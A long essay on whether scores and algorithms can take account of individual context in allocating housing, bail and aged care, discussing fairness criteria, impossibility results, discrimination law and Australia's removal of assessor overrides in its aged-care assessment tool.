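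Most particularists accept that two cases alike in every respect call for the same verdict, so they can't easily deny that some function gives the right answers. They can still deny that anyone could write it down or learn it. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity defends a weaker version of particularism, in which some facts count for a verdict in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. If he is right, the function would be easier to specify, because a council could fix which way severe pain, say, counts and let a model learn the rest.

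What the model learns still depends on the target its designers choose. If the target is hospital admissions, the weight the model gives each factor can change with the context, but the target stays the same. McDowell's good judge, by contrast, also has to see which concern should guide her, such as Irene's dread of being alone.

The council could instead train the model on caseworkers' verdicts, which might also reflect changes of concern. But this would work only if the verdicts were worth imitating. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way about 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Facts missing from the data may explain why some apparently similar cases got different rulings, but they don't easily explain the gap between the two figures, because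 they should lower both.

A model could also go wrong like the man who wrote 1004, because past cases fit many different functions, and some of these will give absurd answers about the next unusual applicant. McDowell's argument doesn't show that it must. On his account, people learn to judge from a few examples and some surrounding talk, without being given a complete principle. A model trained on examples is in some ways closer to a person learning this way than to a rulebook. But a new caseworker has grown up among people who find the same things cruel or trivial, which gives the council some reason to trust her with a case that nobody foresaw. With a model, the council has to rely much more on tests, and it can only test the kinds of case it has thought of.

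### How much official judgement follows rules already

Magistrates' rulings are fairly predictable, which is a problem for the view that officials usually exercise judgement that can't be codified. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues found all the simple decision trees that fitted the rulings about as well as the best one. They then set aside the cases that all of these trees got wrong, about 18 per cent. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining rulings. The 85 per cent figure overstates how well simple rules work, because the researchers had already removed the cases that the trees couldn't predict. The study also describes how magistrates decide, which may not be how they should decide.

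The 18 per cent are more interesting for the critic. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these cases, and every one involved an error on a form, charges in another county that the data didn't include, or details that the magistrate knew but the data left out. In one pair of cases, two men faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate released the first man on a personal bond but not the second, and it is hard to imagine anyone objecting that they should have been treated alike because they faced the same class of charge.

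Aristotle would recognise this as a general category that fits its cases badly, but correcting it doesn't require judgement that can't be written as a rule. Manchanda and colleagues point out that the court could record the severity of an assault if people mentioned it consistently.

### Schauer's defence of generalising

Frederick Schauer thinks critics are mistaken about the alternative. In *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft book chapter, he discusses Betty Smith, who sued a bus company after a bus forced her car off the road in Massachusetts in 1941. It was about one in the morning and she couldn't identify the bus, but only one company had a licence to run buses on that route. The court refused to let a jury consider her case because she had no "direct" evidence that the bus belonged to the company.

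Schauer imagines that she had instead claimed to see the company's name on the bus. In his example, she saw it on a foggy night, without her glasses, from 300 feet away, as the bus drove off at an angle, and she mentioned it only after talking to a lawyer. He thinks the same court would almost certainly have let a jury hear this testimony, although it is worse evidence than the licence.

People also tend to overrate witnesses because they forget how common or rare the thing reported is. Schauer borrows an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which 85 per cent of a town's taxis are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that a blue taxi caused an accident. In 100 accidents involving the town's taxis, she would correctly report a blue taxi 12 times and mistake a green one for blue 17 times. When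 she reports a blue taxi, the chance that it was green is therefore 17 in 29, or about 59 per cent.

Schauer's more basic argument is that individual assessment also generalises. Suppose Smith had a blind passenger who recognised the bus by its sound. The passenger could do so only because most things that had sounded like that before were buses. Sight works much the same way, though sighted people rarely notice. Liu and Liang (2020) quote Schauer's later remark that an apparently individualised analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". The caseworker's concern for Irene fits this description too. She expects Irene to stop taking her tablets partly because she has seen other people do so when a carer left.

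No one really wants a decision to consider everything about a person, either. A court would not have let Smith testify that she badly needed the money, that the company could easily afford to pay, or that she had lived an exemplary life. It would have excluded such testimony under general rules about what usually helps a court decide well.

Schauer also argues that a crude rule can lead to fewer mistakes than judging each case. Suppose a town bans all vehicles from a park to keep it quiet. If 80 of the next 100 vehicles are noisy and the other 20 are quiet electric cars or bicycles, the ban wrongly excludes 20. A perfect guard judging each vehicle by its noise would make no mistakes, but one who misjudges some vehicles or lets in his friends' motorcycles could easily make 25. According to *Profiles Probabilities and Stereotypes*, a review of Schauer's 2003 book, he adds that generalising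 costs less and that its results are widely seen as more uniform and fair.

These arguments are very strong against anyone who says that a person's case can be judged without generalising, but weaker against someone who objects only to certain generalisations. Schauer discusses a puzzle from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in which 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have bought tickets. If the organisers sue a spectator at random, there is a 50.1 per cent chance that he got in without paying, which seems to meet the usual standard of proof in a civil case. Cohen thinks it would be profoundly unjust to find against him.

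Testimony from a witness who saw the spectator climb the fence would also rest on generalisations, about eyesight and about people who climb fences. But it would depend much more on what he did than the ticket count does. If he had bought a ticket, she probably wouldn't have seen him climbing, whereas the count would have been almost exactly the same. Someone can therefore accept most of what Schauer says and still think that the spectator has a complaint.

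### Using everything known, or respecting a person's choices

Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, compare two philosophical accounts of this complaint by applying them to the same case. Parker, a college's head of admissions, rejects an applicant called Muhammad after glancing at his CV. He assumes from the name that Muhammad belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate, and he doesn't want to risk admitting a criminal.

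On Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account, you treat someone as an individual exactly when you consider all the relevant information about them that you could reasonably get, whether statistical or not. Parker fails to meet this standard because he ignored the CV in front of him.

Benjamin Eidelson objects that this is only a general duty to be careful with evidence, which doesn't explain why Muhammad in particular has been wronged. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he argues that the duty is to respect a morally important property of persons, which he explains through the idea of autonomy. His account still allows generalising. In *Beyond "Fairness"* (2025), Sabera describes it as requiring both that we treat a person's past choices as their own and that we recognise their ability to reflect on their inclinations and choose differently in future. Parker fails because he treats Muhammad's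 group as settling what Muhammad will do.

Suppose the council buys a model that reads everything in an applicant's file, including the caseworker's notes about Irene's sister. The model passes Lippert-Rasmussen's test if the file contains everything relevant that the council could reasonably find out. On his account, using a formula isn't wrong in itself. The original form fails because the caseworker already knew about the sister and the council gave her no way to use that knowledge. But if learning such things took several hours per applicant, the council might say that they weren't reasonably available. Irene's claim to have her circumstances considered would then depend on how long they took to discover.

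Eidelson's account is about how the council uses what is in the file. Suppose the council refuses a flat to anybody with three arrests because such people tend to lose their tenancies. Colin has three, all from when he was drinking, and he stopped a year ago. If the rule gives him no way to show that he has changed, the council is ignoring his capacity to choose differently. A model that counted both the arrests and the year without drinking would be easier to defend.

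But the account does little to explain Irene's complaint. Her sister's decision to emigrate isn't Irene's choice, and a council that overlooks it has missed a reason to help Irene but needn't doubt her ability to run her own life. Lippert-Rasmussen explains her complaint better, and Eidelson explains Colin's.

Suppose a housing officer called Joan spends an hour with each applicant. She reads every file, asks what people have tried to do about their problems, and takes their plans seriously. She is also easily swayed by a good storyteller. She picks the person who most needs the flat in 60 of 100 lettings, while the model would have done so in 70.

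Joan passes Eidelson's test. She seems to pass Lippert-Rasmussen's as well, because he requires the information to inform her decision but doesn't say she must weigh it well. If he did require that, Joan would fail, but treating people as individuals would then be hard to distinguish from deciding accurately. On any account that Joan passes, an institution can treat people as individuals and get worse results. In ten of the 100 lettings, the person the model would have chosen loses the flat to someone who needs it less. That person also has a serious complaint, even if Joan listened to them kindly for an hour.

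Both accounts are open to doubt. Munch and Knudsen point out that wrongly locking someone up disregards their autonomy but doesn't obviously disregard their individuality, so respecting one can't be the same as respecting the other. They propose that we should instead pay attention to people as agents, which sometimes means recognising what they do together as members of a group.

### When better results don't settle the matter

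Results matter less when the state punishes people. Sabera uses Eidelson's conditions to argue that courts should never increase a sentence because of a prediction. Suppose that 90 of every 100 offenders with a certain record commit another crime, and a judge gives everyone with that record an extra year in prison to prevent it. Even if crime falls, each offender can object that the extra year is for something he hasn't done, and a more accurate prediction wouldn't change that.

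Renée Jorgensen is more open to prediction. As Sabera explains it, Jorgensen thinks legal procedures must be justifiable to the people subject to them. A prediction should use factors that people can control, it should be clear enough for them to criticise, and any extra burden on them should come with benefits that outweigh it. Sabera replies that it is hard to separate what people control from what they don't. For example, the risk tool COMPAS includes a question about how often a defendant feels discouraged, and growing up in a poor area can affect the answer.

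Neither argument applies easily to the flat. When Colin loses it to someone in greater need, the council isn't punishing him. Requiring the council to consider only factors within people's control would even be perverse, since nobody chooses kidney failure and it should obviously count. Someone has to go without, and the main thing an applicant can ask is that the council give proper weight to their need. If a score did this better than any caseworker, Irene would have a much weaker complaint than the prisoner.

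### Binns on individual justice

Reuben Binns thinks even a very good score falls short of *individual justice*, the ideal that an official should assess each person on their own merits, without generalising from earlier cases (*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, 2019). German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, "justice in the particular case". A trained model can't meet this ideal however many features it uses, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same features. Researchers also use a criterion called individual fairness, which requires similar results for similar people, but Binns argues that it too treats a person as one of a group of people with much the same features.

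*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) similarly argues that predictive algorithms in court are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because the algorithms get their authority from facts about populations.

If individual justice means not generalising at all, Schauer's argument refutes it. A caseworker who had learned nothing from earlier applicants wouldn't know that losing a carer is dangerous. Binns's ideal is more plausible if it means that an official stays open to kinds of facts or reasons that nobody listed in advance. That openness is an advantage over a form with 20 boxes, but less clearly one over a language model that can read whatever Irene writes. The claim that only a human should decide therefore needs a reason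 other than the range of information a human can consider.

Binns himself points out that people may not have equal access to human judgement. An applicant who speaks confidently, or whose sister is a retired nurse, is more likely to persuade a caseworker that her case is special. Colin may have an equally good story but not know that anyone would want to hear it. In the Texas study, a defendant's prospects also depended heavily on which magistrate was sitting that day. Models of two magistrates gave different results for 94 per cent of defendants aged 24 or younger, though each magistrate may have believed that he or she was judging every young person individually.

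### Being heard, getting reasons and having someone to blame

If a score never made a mistake, it would always identify the applicant who most needs the flat, including in cases like Irene's. Anyone who still objected to it would need a reason other than accuracy.

They might say that people are entitled to a hearing. Hearings usually help officials get things right by revealing facts such as the sister's plans, but that benefit disappears if the score is perfect. Irene still has a stake in the decision and may want to put her own case to the people who make it. The chance to do so is worth something, though probably less to most applicants than the flat is. It is also difficult to provide on its own, because if the caseworker listened to Irene for an hour and had no power to change the result, Irene would be right to feel that the council had wasted her time.

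People seem to care about more than accuracy. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants to rate the fairness of ways of making decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. They gave the lowest scores to decisions made entirely by machine and the highest to machine predictions with a lot of human involvement. Their beliefs about accuracy explained only part of the difference. But we can't infer from these ratings what institutions owe people, and some participants may have preferred human involvement just because they were used to human officials.

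A score can more easily come with reasons. In experiments reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), people who compared several explanations of automated decisions preferred those that showed how different facts would have changed the result to those that pointed to a similar past case. An applicant can check a fact or try to change it, but she can do little about another person's similar case.

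Defenders of algorithms have a good reply to the view that only humans give real reasons. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire that holds people to the standards usually set for machines, points out that we can't extract someone's reasons by observing their brain, while simple algorithms are easy to interpret. Joan might sincerely tell Colin that she chose Irene because Irene's need was greater, when she had really chosen Irene because she liked her. With a published formula, Colin could at least work out exactly why he lost. But the formula wouldn't explain why the council gave admissions so much weight, and only a person could answer for that choice.

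The critic's case for a human decision-maker is strongest here. European law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* explains. One reason for this right is that software can't take responsibility for a decision. The officials who chose the formula can defend it as a policy, but they never considered Irene. If her caseworker makes the decision, Irene can ask for a justification, and the caseworker can admit a mistake and face consequences for carelessness.

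The defender can reply that the council could name an officer to answer for every letting, including those that the score determines. That would be better than having nobody answer for them, but it would be unfair to hold the officer responsible for a result she thought was wrong and had no power to stop.

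## Whether fairness criteria put context back

Suppose the council accepts many of these complaints but wants to keep its score. Researchers who work on fairness in machine learning would probably advise it to add a condition, such as requiring the score to work as well for women as for men. Premise 6 implies that no such condition can restore what the form and the objective left out.

### Adding a condition to the objective

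A *fairness criterion* is a statistical condition on decisions or errors, which researchers usually check by comparing groups. Designers who apply one still optimise a quantity, whether they look for the most accurate rule that meets the condition or subtract a penalty from the objective for any departure from it.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the council's model rates each applicant high-risk or low-risk. A year later, before anyone has received a flat, the council checks who went into hospital.

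| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 50 | 25 |
| High-risk and admitted | 30 | 15 |
| Rated low-risk | 50 | 75 |
| Low-risk and admitted | 10 | 15 |
| Admissions that the model missed | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| False alarms among people not admitted | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

These ratings are *calibrated*, because a high rating means a 60 per cent chance of admission for men and women alike, and a low rating means 20 per cent. But they don't have *equal error rates*, because the model gave low ratings to half of the women who were admitted and a quarter of the men. They also fail *demographic parity*, which requires the same share of each group to get a high rating.

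When an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a score that makes any mistakes can't both be calibrated and have equal error rates. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors proved one version of this result, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved another. The reason is a piece of arithmetic that holds within any group:

$$\frac{\text{high-risk, admitted}}{\text{high-risk, not admitted}} = \frac{\text{admitted}}{\text{not admitted}} \times \frac{\text{share of admitted rated high-risk}}{\text{share of not admitted rated high-risk}}$$

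For men the right-hand side is $\frac{40}{60} \times \frac{30/40}{20/60} = 1.5$, and for women it is $\frac{30}{70} \times \frac{15/30}{10/70} = 1.5$. If the error rates were equal, the last fraction would be the same for both groups. The first fraction would still differ, so a high rating would mean something different for men than for women.

This is how both sides of the dispute over the court risk tool COMPAS could be right. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that the tool's predictions were equally accurate for both groups.

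A fairness criterion adds some context, because it depends on whose cases the model gets wrong. But it applies to group totals and adds nothing to any individual's record. If the council lowered the threshold for women until the model missed the same share of each group, Irene might get a flat, but she would get it because she is a woman, and the calculation would still leave out her sister.

Fairness can even be a reason to leave facts out of a decision. Mitchell and colleagues mention a pretrial risk tool that stopped counting a missed court date after a certain time, and US credit reports, which drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years.

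Adding a fairness criterion can also make optimisation treat individuals worse. Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, imagine a university that must have the same graduation rate among the men and women it admits. Suppose it admits 100 men, of whom 60 will graduate, and 50 women, of whom 45 will. To bring the women's rate down to 60 per cent, it could admit another 150 women who each have an even chance of graduating. It could also admit 25 women who are certain to drop out. If every student takes up staff time, the second option requires less of it, but it passes over women who are more likely to graduate.

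Favier and Calders call this cherry-picking. They prove that for a wide range of criteria the optimal rule may have to cherry-pick, even if nobody intends any harm. Some criteria, including demographic parity, avoid this under a standard way of valuing decisions, because the optimal rule then just sets a different threshold for each group. The result is therefore a good reason to choose criteria carefully rather than to reject them all.

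### Fairness as a property of the setting

A broader criticism is that fairness criteria repeat the original mistake, because they define fairness without its context. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) lists five "traps" of this kind. Its main premise is that fairness belongs to a whole social or legal system, such as a court, and the model is only one part of that system.

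A fairness guarantee can fail if developers test the model without accounting for the people who use it. For example, a developer might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some figure if courts use certain thresholds, but that guarantee may not hold if judges follow the tool only some of the time. The guarantee is most reliable where officials have the least discretion, because when a score decides every case by itself, the model's error rates are also the institution's error rates.

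Another trap is to assume that a model built for one setting will work in another. When an employer screens job applications, a wrong rejection ends someone's chances, while a wrong acceptance leads to an unnecessary interview. At a bail hearing, a false alarm can put someone in jail. A fairness criterion that equalises the less harmful error in one setting may therefore equalise the more harmful one in another. Selbst and colleagues compare this problem to one described by the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French generators and light bulbs in West Africa. The equipment failed there because its designers hadn't considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

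They add that a model fitted closely to one court or employer isn't portable, which is Nguyen's trade-off again. The lack of portability needn't matter to a council that lets flats in one town, but it's a serious problem for a company that wants to sell the same product to 200 councils.

The "formalism trap" is the mistake of assuming that a formula can capture the whole meaning of fairness. US employment regulators have a rule of thumb that a hiring test may be discriminatory if one group passes at less than 80 per cent of another group's rate. Researchers have turned this into a formal measure of bias, but in law it is only the first step. A program that checks only this ratio leaves out the next steps, in which the employer can argue that the test is necessary for the job and the applicant can reply that an equally effective test would have excluded fewer people.

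Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least some of the people and institutions around a model when analysing whether it is fair, and not building the model if the setting is too complex or the meaning of fairness too contested. They don't conclude that designers should give up mathematics, so their list supports the claim that fairness research often loses context, but not the claim that it must.

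Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, start from the premise that unfairness is "diagnosable in context", whereas fairness in the abstract is hazy. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that similar people should be treated similarly, but this principle doesn't tell the council whether Irene and Colin are similar. A designer who writes a formula for similarity has already answered that question. They also object to calling the Kleinberg and Chouldechova results "the impossibility of fairness", because the results show only that particular statistics can't all be balanced at once. People still have to work out which of those statistics matter in a given case.

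The claim about similarity is right, but context isn't always enough to reveal unfairness. Researchers found racial bias in the health programme that predicted costs when they compared many patients. A doctor looking at one patient's score had little chance of noticing it.

### Discrimination case by case

European discrimination law offers a test of whether a metric could replace judgement about fairness. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) reviewed how the European Court of Justice decides whether an apparently neutral rule discriminates. The court asks whether the rule affects, for example, "considerably more" women than men, but it rarely sets a numerical threshold. It has found apparent discrimination where women made up 80, 87 or 89 per cent of those affected, and one of its advisers thought that 60 per cent would probably be too few. But a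 smaller disparity can be enough if it has lasted for years, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted smaller disparities when the victims belonged to a minority such as the Roma.

Courts also disagree about whom to compare. In a Danish case about extra identity checks for car loans, the European court held that someone's country of birth doesn't by itself show their ethnic origin, so the claimant had not identified a disadvantaged ethnic group. A Swedish court accepted that a language requirement for a job could disadvantage anyone who wasn't Swedish, although it found the requirement justified.

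Wachter and colleagues argue that the law deliberately leaves these choices to judges, while automation needs fixed rules or thresholds. This is a convincing description of the law in 2020, and it shows that no single fixed metric matches the law. But simple models predicted many of the Texas magistrates' rulings, so the argument doesn't rule out software that could predict what a court would decide. Even a correct prediction wouldn't give a software company the authority to decide the case. Wachter and colleagues worry about developers setting the legal threshold by default, partly because developers have no democratic mandate to do so.

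Wachter and colleagues still want judges to use statistics. A job advertisement that excludes immigrants is plainly discriminatory, but people rarely know how an algorithm treated everyone else. Case-by-case judgement can also become so subjective that it helps would-be discriminators. They therefore propose *conditional demographic disparity* as a standard piece of evidence. It compares a group's share of those rejected with its share of those accepted, among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

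Their example is a 1975 study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, yet no department showed a significant bias against women. Women had more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In figures for six departments, women made up 32 per cent of those admitted and 46 per cent of those rejected. Adjusting for department changed these shares to 42 and 40 per cent, which removed the apparent bias against women.

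The arithmetic can't show whether the adjustment is fair. It seems reasonable if applicants freely chose their departments. But if the university had given too few places to the subjects that women preferred, comparing applicants within departments would hide the unfairness. Wachter and colleagues propose using a formula to organise the evidence and leaving the courts to judge from the context whether the adjustment is fair.

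### Can an algorithm be fair?

Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) goes further and questions whether it makes sense to call an algorithm fair. His key premise is that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to Megan Stevenson's research, which he quotes, the main reason was that judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in mixed urban ones. Within the same county, release rose by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the tool alone wouldn't have revealed this.

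An algorithm can also pass a fairness test and be useless. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to a video, Retorio, software that assesses job applicants on video, gave the same person a much higher score. Narayanan suspects that many such tools are little better than random number generators. A random score would satisfy demographic parity and have equal error rates across groups, because it wouldn't depend on anything about the applicant.

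Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, give a related example of a judge who refuses parole to every prisoner without considering any of their cases. He treats all groups alike, but each prisoner has a complaint that doesn't depend on how the judge treated anyone else. Irene's complaint is similar. If the council overlooked departing carers equally often for men and women, she would still have lost the flat because of something it overlooked.

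These examples show that meeting a criterion doesn't make a decision fair, but failing one can still be evidence of a problem. Narayanan himself lists some cases where attention to disparities led to improvements, such as Amazon abandoning software that marked down women's job applications. He thinks fairness metrics are useful for diagnosing a problem but that designers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. The term "category error" therefore fits a certificate declaring an algorithm fair, but is too strong for a report that the algorithm's mistakes fall mostly on one group.

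### Predicting and allocating

Most fairness criteria apply to predictions, although people mainly care about who gets what. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) separate prediction from distribution. For example, a job agency first predicts who will still be unemployed in six months, then uses a distribution rule to decide who gets training. The rule might give places to those worst off, to everyone below some minimum, or to those who have contributed most. Kuppler and colleagues think the prediction should describe the world accurately, including its injustices, and the distribution rule should correct those injustices.

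Suppose 100 women and 100 men register with the agency, which has 60 training places. Because of employers' prejudice, 40 of the women will still be unemployed in six months, compared with 20 of the men. If the agency predicts perfectly who they are and trains them all, 40 places go to women and 20 to men. Demographic parity is intended to prevent discrimination, but here it would stop the agency from responding fully to the employers' prejudice. It would require 30 places for each group, so ten women who needed training would miss out while ten men who were about to find work got it.

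Their argument depends on a distribution rule that uses the forecast well, and they concede they are hoping for a benevolent decision-maker. An agency that wanted quick successes could use the same accurate forecast to send women less help.

The political theorist Jon Elster studied how institutions choose rules for distributing scarce goods. He called the subject *local justice* because a principle that suits one institution may not suit another. Das (2022) applies the idea to algorithms in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*. Three of Elster's principles are much like the need, utility and benefit that the British liver doctors compared. Most US homelessness services go by need. A selective school goes by utility if it chooses the most gifted children because they will be best off afterwards, even when it adds little to what they would have achieved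 anyway. Battlefield medics go by benefit when they pass over both the lightly wounded and the dying.

Institutions also use lotteries and waiting time, which is how Colin won the tie with Irene. Das doesn't think any one principle is always best. For example, transplant services often put the sickest patients first even when treating healthier ones would give better results overall, partly because people would otherwise feel society might abandon them. This is context about the institution, and the council could build it into its objective by choosing the principle that suits supported housing.

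Das points out that decisions that are each locally just can add up to an injustice for one group. A family might narrowly miss out on a flat, a school place and a course of treatment under three defensible rules. None of the three institutions would have reason to notice, because each would see only its own decision.

### When a calibrated score still leaves a gap

The strongest argument for context within optimisation comes from a set of theorems about housing allocation in Los Angeles. Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, report that the county had over 69,000 homeless people and only around 30,000 permanent housing units. Applicants answer a survey that gives them a vulnerability score from 0 to 17, and case managers use the score to recommend a type of housing. Who gets a home also depends on which units are available and whom landlords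 will accept, and caseworkers have described many Black clients whom no landlord would take. In 2018 a committee of the county's homelessness authority found that the system matched Black and white people to housing at equal rates, but that Black people returned to homelessness more often.

Jo and colleagues proved that if an institution treats people with the same score alike, different groups will usually end up with unequal outcomes, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. Outcomes also depend on how much housing helps each person and on how many members of each group have each score, and the score doesn't control either.

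Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people. Group A has 40 people with high vulnerability scores and group B has 60. In both groups, 20 per cent of high scorers and 60 per cent of low scorers would be stably housed in two years without a flat. A flat raises the chance of being stably housed by 60 percentage points for half of the high scorers in each group, and by 20 points for the other half. The council has 50 flats and gives them to half of the high scorers in each group, chosen at random.

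| People stably housed after two years | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No flats | 44 | 36 |
| Flats by vulnerability score | 52 | 48 |
| Flats to the high scorers who gain most | 56 | 54 |

The score leaves a gap of four people, even though it is accurate and the council treats equal scores equally. If the council also knows who would gain most, it can house ten more people with the same number of flats and halve the gap. But 50 very vulnerable people who would gain less then have no chance of a flat.

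Extra information never has to widen the gap between groups. A policy can always ignore it, so the smallest achievable gap is never larger than before. Jo and colleagues prove that in some populations it is strictly smaller. However, their theorems compare only the gap, which a policy could also narrow by giving the better-off group less effective help.

They also prove that using further recorded facts about people, beyond their risk and their likely gain from housing, can make outcomes fairer still. But if the council already knows everyone's likely gain exactly, it can't learn from a further fact who would benefit more. The fact can narrow the gap only by helping the council identify members of the worse-off group, as a postcode might, so this isn't quite what the critic wants. Jo and colleagues show that a policy using group membership directly can do at least as well, though institutions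 usually aren't allowed to use one.

The earlier step, from risk to likely gain, is the one that helps Irene. Her sister's departure changes how much a support worker's visits would help her, so a council that optimises outcomes has a reason to ask about carers. Because these theorems concern recorded facts, they support improving the form more than relying on a caseworker's judgement.

### Trade-offs that caseworkers face too

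Defenders of explicit criteria can reply that these conflicts would remain without the model. The arithmetic behind the impossibility result uses only counts of who got a high rating and who went into hospital. If caseworkers had rated the same 200 men and women by judgement and made some mistakes, their ratings couldn't have been calibrated with equal error rates either, though the council might never have found out which criterion they failed.

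An unstated standard can also be a bad one. Das recalls the Seattle committee that chose patients for dialysis in the 1960s. It relied heavily on judgements of social worth, which gave a lot of weight to economic status. A hospital would have found it much harder to publish a formula that gave patients points for higher economic status.

Narayanan agrees that officials who use algorithms have to state their goals, but he doubts that people can do a good job of this in advance. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover what they value by choosing between specific policies. Someone may not know how much liberty she would trade for more safety, but still know which of two bail policies she prefers.

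This is a good objection to asking councillors for an objective before anyone has built a model, but a weaker one to showing them what several objectives would do. Councillors who couldn't say how much equality between groups is worth could still compare the last two rows of the table above and choose one. Narayanan similarly suggests that officials settle their goals while analysts build and test the models. But the councillors would be choosing before anyone had applied, so their choice couldn't take account of what a caseworker later learned about an applicant.

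## Human overrides and exceptions to a computed result

An override comes much later than the choice of a fairness criterion, after the caseworker has met Irene, heard about her sister and seen the computer select Colin. If the council lets the caseworker change the result, what the form left out can still affect who gets the flat. Premise 6 implies that even this remedy would fail. Australia has done the opposite on a large scale since November 2025, when its government stopped assessors from changing the level of home care that a computer assigns to older people.

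### What Australian assessors enter

Support at Home is a government scheme that pays for services such as nursing and personal care for older people living at home. Anyone who wants it has to go through the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire with 13 sections. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) describes what assessors do with it. They ask how well the person walks, washes, cooks and manages money, and where possible they watch the person do it. They also use standard clinical tests, including a 15-question depression scale and a screening test for dementia. A complicated assessment can take three hours, though assessors do about 24 per cent of them by phone, according to evidence to a Senate inquiry in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*

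Two algorithms use the answers. The first sets the person's level of funding based on what they can do, how much of the help they need is already in place, and complications such as poor eyesight or the lack of a carer. It places them in one of eight Support at Home levels, sends them to a more basic programme, or rules them ineligible for both. The second rates their priority as urgent, high, medium or standard (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home*, 2025), and this rating affects how long they wait for the money.

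The council's form had no box for Irene's sister, but the Australian tool can take someone like her into account. Assessors must answer yes or no when asked whether the person needs services urgently, and they can answer yes if a carer can't go on. The guidance mentions carers whose own circumstances have changed. It also distinguishes a carer in crisis from one who is exhausted but still coping, a distinction assessors can only make by judgement. Some context and qualitative judgement therefore enter the calculation, but only as a single yes or no.

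Whatever else assessors learn goes into free-text fields, which the algorithms don't use. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told senators that including them was "not practical". Assessors use these notes afterwards to write a support plan, which sets out the person's goals and recommends services. The notes can therefore affect how someone spends their funding, but not how much they get or when. The independent senator David Pocock asked how important the notes could be if the algorithms don't use them. Language models have made it much more practical to process such notes, but The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the department said it has no plans to use AI for assessments.

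### How assessors lost the override

In a small trial in 2022, in which actors played older people, assessors could override the tool's result. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, and the change took effect with the new scheme on 1 November 2025. Emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show that officials were circulating "dot points on override" less than three weeks before that date. According to HelloCare (2026), assessors had expected to keep the power. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the outcome a betrayal of what the group had intended.

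The Aged Care Rules 2025 set criteria for each funding level, and it is unlawful to approve a level other than the one those criteria produce. The software still has an override button because assessors need it for other purposes, such as recommending a nursing home without any services at the person's own home. The manual warns them that the button also allows changes they must not make.

A second official, the assessment delegate, formally approves the result. Pocock asked what delegates were for if they were "the decision maker" but had to accept the algorithm's output. Atkinson replied that they check whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly. Since 29 June 2026, delegates have also been able to return a finished assessment once for the assessor to correct errors.

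Letting assessors correct answers helps if somebody ticked the wrong box, but not if an assessor thinks that every answer is right and the result is wrong. She can then change the result only by changing an answer she believes is right, as child welfare workers did when they gamed a risk tool they distrusted. An open override would be better even for people who want to keep the algorithm, because assessors would have to give reasons and the department could look for patterns in them. If assessors quietly exaggerate instead, the records will make the algorithm look more accurate than it is.

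### What the inquiries found

Complaints began soon after the change. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reports that the system gave a man a low priority before he died, and that the government had quietly begun a rapid review. The industry body Ageing Australia says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These cases show that errors can occur, but not how common they are.

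Figures on formal reviews don't resolve that question either. Officials told the Senate inquiry that 24 of the first 181 completed reviews had led to a different decision. Aged Care Guide reports larger totals: 92 decisions upheld, 132 changed or set aside, 215 requests withdrawn and 102 with no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on, or 24 per cent of all 541 requests. But people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good reason for one. The legal criteria presumably bind reviewers too, so a changed decision may mean that an answer used to compute the result was wrong, whereas critics mainly object to wrong results computed from correct answers.

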